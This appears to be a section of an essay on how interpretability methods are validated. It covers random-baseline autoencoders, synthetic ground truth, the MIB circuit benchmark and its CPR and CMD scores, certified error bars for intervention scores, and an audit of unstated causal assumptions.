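If learned directions mattered much to these scores, the gaps should be larger. But the soft-frozen version, which matched ordinary autoencoders on feature descriptions, still leaves room for learning. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction. That is a strong match, since two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The fully frozen versions are the stricter test, and Korznikov and colleagues describe those as competitive too.

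This kind of comparison takes a lot of computation. Each autoencoder took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so a test with 20 random versions would take about ten days on the same GPU.

### When researchers know the right answer

A method can beat a random baseline and still find the wrong mechanism. To test for this, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations in 100 dimensions, each the sum of about 20 active features out of 3,200 with known directions. They gave each autoencoder the right number of features and sparsity, which researchers never know for a real model.

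When all features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true features (one found 3 out of 3,200). The fourth, which keeps exactly the $k$ largest features for each input, found 99.9%. With more realistic frequencies, where some features were thousands of times as common as others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The best one found 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An autoencoder may therefore miss the cause of a behaviour that seldom appears in its training text.

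The same approach works for circuits. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained a model to do the Mary and John task using a circuit they specified in advance. They then measured how often each method ranked a connection that belonged to the circuit above one that didn't. Attribution patching got this right 73% of the time, and its best variant 81%. Patching each connection exactly, which attribution patching is meant to approximate, got it right only 28% of the time. That is worse than guessing, even though exact patching was the best method for finding a circuit in GPT-2 that reproduces the model's behaviour.

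Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. It also measures each connection separately, and those measurements may poorly predict the effect of removing many connections together. One built-in circuit is too little evidence to rank the methods, but it shows that a method can reproduce behaviour well in one model and do badly at finding the known circuit in another.

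### A shared benchmark

The known circuit is a small part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). Before MIB, researchers mostly tested new methods on tasks and measures they chose themselves. MIB fixes the tasks, the models and the pairs of prompts used for patching, and it scores submissions on test data hidden from competitors. The tasks include the Mary and John sentences, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

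One track is for methods that find circuits. The score starts from the share of the model's behaviour that a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ recovers:

$$f(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a difference in logits, $\mathcal{N}$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. Each method produces a series of circuits $\mathcal{C}_k$ that contain a growing share $k$ of the connections, and two scores summarise the series:

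$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)|\,dk$$

CPR is higher for circuits that do the task well, while CMD gets worse as a circuit's performance departs from the full model's in either direction. A circuit that leaves out the heads that lower the right answer's score can do better than the full model, for example with $f$ at 1.2. This raises CPR but worsens CMD, so CMD is more useful to researchers who want to know how the model works.

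The table gives the CMD, where 0 is perfect, for some of the methods. The methods in the last two rows combine attribution patching with integrated gradients, which reduces errors from saturation.

| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Mary and John, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run |
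| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| With integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| With integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across the benchmark. All the attribution methods beat random circuits by a wide margin, so they find something real. On the hardest questions, though, they were much further from the full model, and plain attribution patching came out ahead.

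A low CMD doesn't guarantee a small circuit. A method would score 0.03 if its circuits recovered none of the model's behaviour until they included 3% of its connections, and all of it from then on. In a large model, 3% of the connections is still far more than anyone could read.

The other track tests whether a method can find a given variable of a causal model inside the network, measured mainly by interchange-intervention accuracy. Distributed alignment search did best overall. In Llama 3.1 8B, it located the position of the right answer to easy science questions with an average accuracy of 74% across layers. Choosing among ordinary neurons gave 69%. Choosing among sparse autoencoder features gave 55%, even though the researchers used the causal model to pick the best features.

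No method reliably found the "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition. Distributed alignment search averaged 54% in Llama and 31% in Gemma 2 2B, where it did slightly worse than choosing neurons. A low score alone doesn't show whether the method failed or the hypothesis was wrong and the model doesn't carry the one. The second explanation is a serious possibility, because Ameisen and colleagues' graph for 36 + 59 had separate paths for the size of the sum and its last digit.

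*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes outside teams' attempts to beat these scores. One team averaged several attribution methods and raised CPR on GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43, but left CMD at 0.03. Another removed connections whose estimated effect changed sign when the team resampled the training examples. This gave some of the best CMD scores on the Mary and John task, but a poor 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, where plain attribution patching had scored 0.09. A third team's method had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.57 on Qwen, so good results on GPT-2 small, the field's favourite model, are a weak guide to how a method will do on other models.

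In the variables track, one team made large gains partly by using non-linear maps. These gains are hard to interpret because Sutter and colleagues fitted non-linear maps perfectly even to networks with random weights. The hidden test data for the Mary and John task contains new names, which should catch some overfitting. Running the winning method on a randomised model would be a more direct check.

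### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Benchmark scores are averages over a sample of interventions, and researchers usually report them without error bars. They may also watch the score as it comes in, stop when it looks good, or search for failures, all of which can bias the result. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) presents a way to get valid error bars even when researchers do these things.

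The researcher first states a distribution of inputs, a distribution $\Pi$ of interventions, and a score $Y$ between 0 and 1. The quantity to certify is the average score $\theta$ over both distributions. If the number of tests $n$ is fixed in advance, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat\theta_n - \theta| \leq \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.043. This doesn't cover someone who checks after every test and stops at a good moment, since each check is another chance to be wrong. The remedy is to spread the allowed error over all possible stopping points by replacing $\delta$ with

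$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

These amounts add up to $\delta$, so the researcher can stop at any time, but the margin after 1,000 tests is 0.095 instead of 0.043.

A method based on betting brings the margin back down. For each possible average $m$, a hypothetical gambler stakes money on the scores at odds that would be fair if $m$ were the true average. If the gambler's money ever grows to 20 times the starting amount, the researcher can reject $m$ at the 95% level. When the scores vary little, the researcher can reject wrong values of $m$ quickly. In a test on GPT-2 small, the margin after 2,000 interventions was about 0.005 with betting and 0.070 without it.

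The researcher can also choose interventions as the test proceeds. At each step, they draw the next one from a mixture of the stated distribution $\Pi$ and a distribution $\tilde q_t$ that concentrates on suspected failures:

$$q_t = (1-\alpha)\,\Pi + \alpha\,\tilde q_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\Pi(I_t)}{q_t(I_t)}$$

The researcher then multiplies the score for intervention $I_t$ by the weight $w_t$. Suppose one intervention makes up 1% of $\Pi$ and the researcher suspects that it breaks the explanation. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and all the extra effort on that intervention, it makes up 30.7% of the tests. Its weight is 0.01/0.307, or about 0.033, so it still counts for 1% of the average. The researcher can test the suspected failure often without making the explanation seem worse overall than it is. In Asiaee's experiments, this method was useful for finding failures but slower for certifying explanations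 that were already good.

A certificate applies only to the stated interventions. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then swapped the values of some of the kept units between images in both the original and simplified networks.

| Units kept | Agreement when 10% of units are swapped | Tests needed to certify at least 90% | Agreement when 50% are swapped |
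|---|---|---|---|
| The 256 that vary most | 99.0% | 64 | 68.9% |
| A random 256 | 95.4% | 249 | 52.1% |

Under mild interventions, even a randomly chosen half of the units is certified for 90% agreement. The certificate is correct, but it is little evidence that a method for choosing units is good. Readers need the result for a random choice to recognise this.

The GPT-2 experiment has a similar limit. Restoring three name-mover heads recovered about 96% of the normal behaviour on the Mary and John task, and restoring 13 heads recovered 97%. The method quickly certified that both circuits recovered at least 90%, but the three heads carry out only the circuit's last step. Asiaee states that the method estimates a score accurately but doesn't establish that the score identifies the right mechanism. All 159 mappings that Méloux and colleagues found for one small network had perfect interchange-intervention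 accuracy, so certification couldn't distinguish them either.

### An audit of unstated assumptions

Researchers need assumptions to infer a mechanism from a score. If they conclude from patching that a circuit performs a task, they assume, among other things, that the patch didn't activate a pathway the model normally leaves unused. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examines how often papers state such assumptions.

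One review of ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing found that none had a section listing its assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without distinguishing the score from the claim, and three did so with caveats. The other two, both about how such scores can mislead, kept the score and the claim separate.

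Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers with two independent coders. The coders again found no paper with a dedicated section, but they had read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract can't contain such a section, so this adds almost nothing to the finding from the ten papers. Either 19 or 26 papers substituted a score for assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. The coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all, compared with about 42% expected by chance.

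Some of the audit's judgements on the ten papers are also debatable. Wang and colleagues tried to falsify their account of the Mary and John circuit with a completeness test, which the circuit failed. The audit records no such attempt, perhaps because Wang and colleagues didn't call completeness an identification assumption.

Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain what changes if an assumption fails. Work on sparse autoencoders, for example, often assumes that the features are the model's own basic units. Lin and Liu cite a later study in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption. If the earlier papers had stated it, readers would have known what to test. The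 case for disclosure doesn't depend much on the counts. Lin and Liu acknowledge that disclosure sections could become boilerplate.

### Is usefulness enough?

Pragmatists think much of this effort is misdirected. If a probe catches harmful requests, a developer can use it whether or not it has found the model's real mechanism for recognising harm. Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps with a concrete task, compared with the best alternative. Smith and colleagues ran this kind of test on jailbreaks, and their team changed its priorities because of the result, without having to settle what the autoencoder features really were.

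I find this persuasive as a way to choose tools, but it doesn't remove the need for the other tests.

 

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a broadly pragmatic view of explanations, but holds that a benchmark of usefulness still needs a null and an estimate of uncertainty. The autoencoders with random parts illustrate why, since they did nearly as well as ordinary ones at two practical tasks, probing and editing. Random features may be just as good for those tasks. But anyone who took the ordinary autoencoder's score as a sign that it had found the model's concepts, and therefore relied on it for some other task, would have been misled.

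A useful tool also needs a stated range of prompts and model versions on which it is valid. Smith and colleagues' probes on autoencoder reconstructions, for example, did noticeably worse on new jailbreaks than their scores on familiar prompts suggested. Further training can also replace a mechanism while the scores on familiar inputs stay the same, as happened in the network that learned modular addition. A developer who relies on a probe would therefore have to repeat the comparison, including the random baseline, after each round of training.
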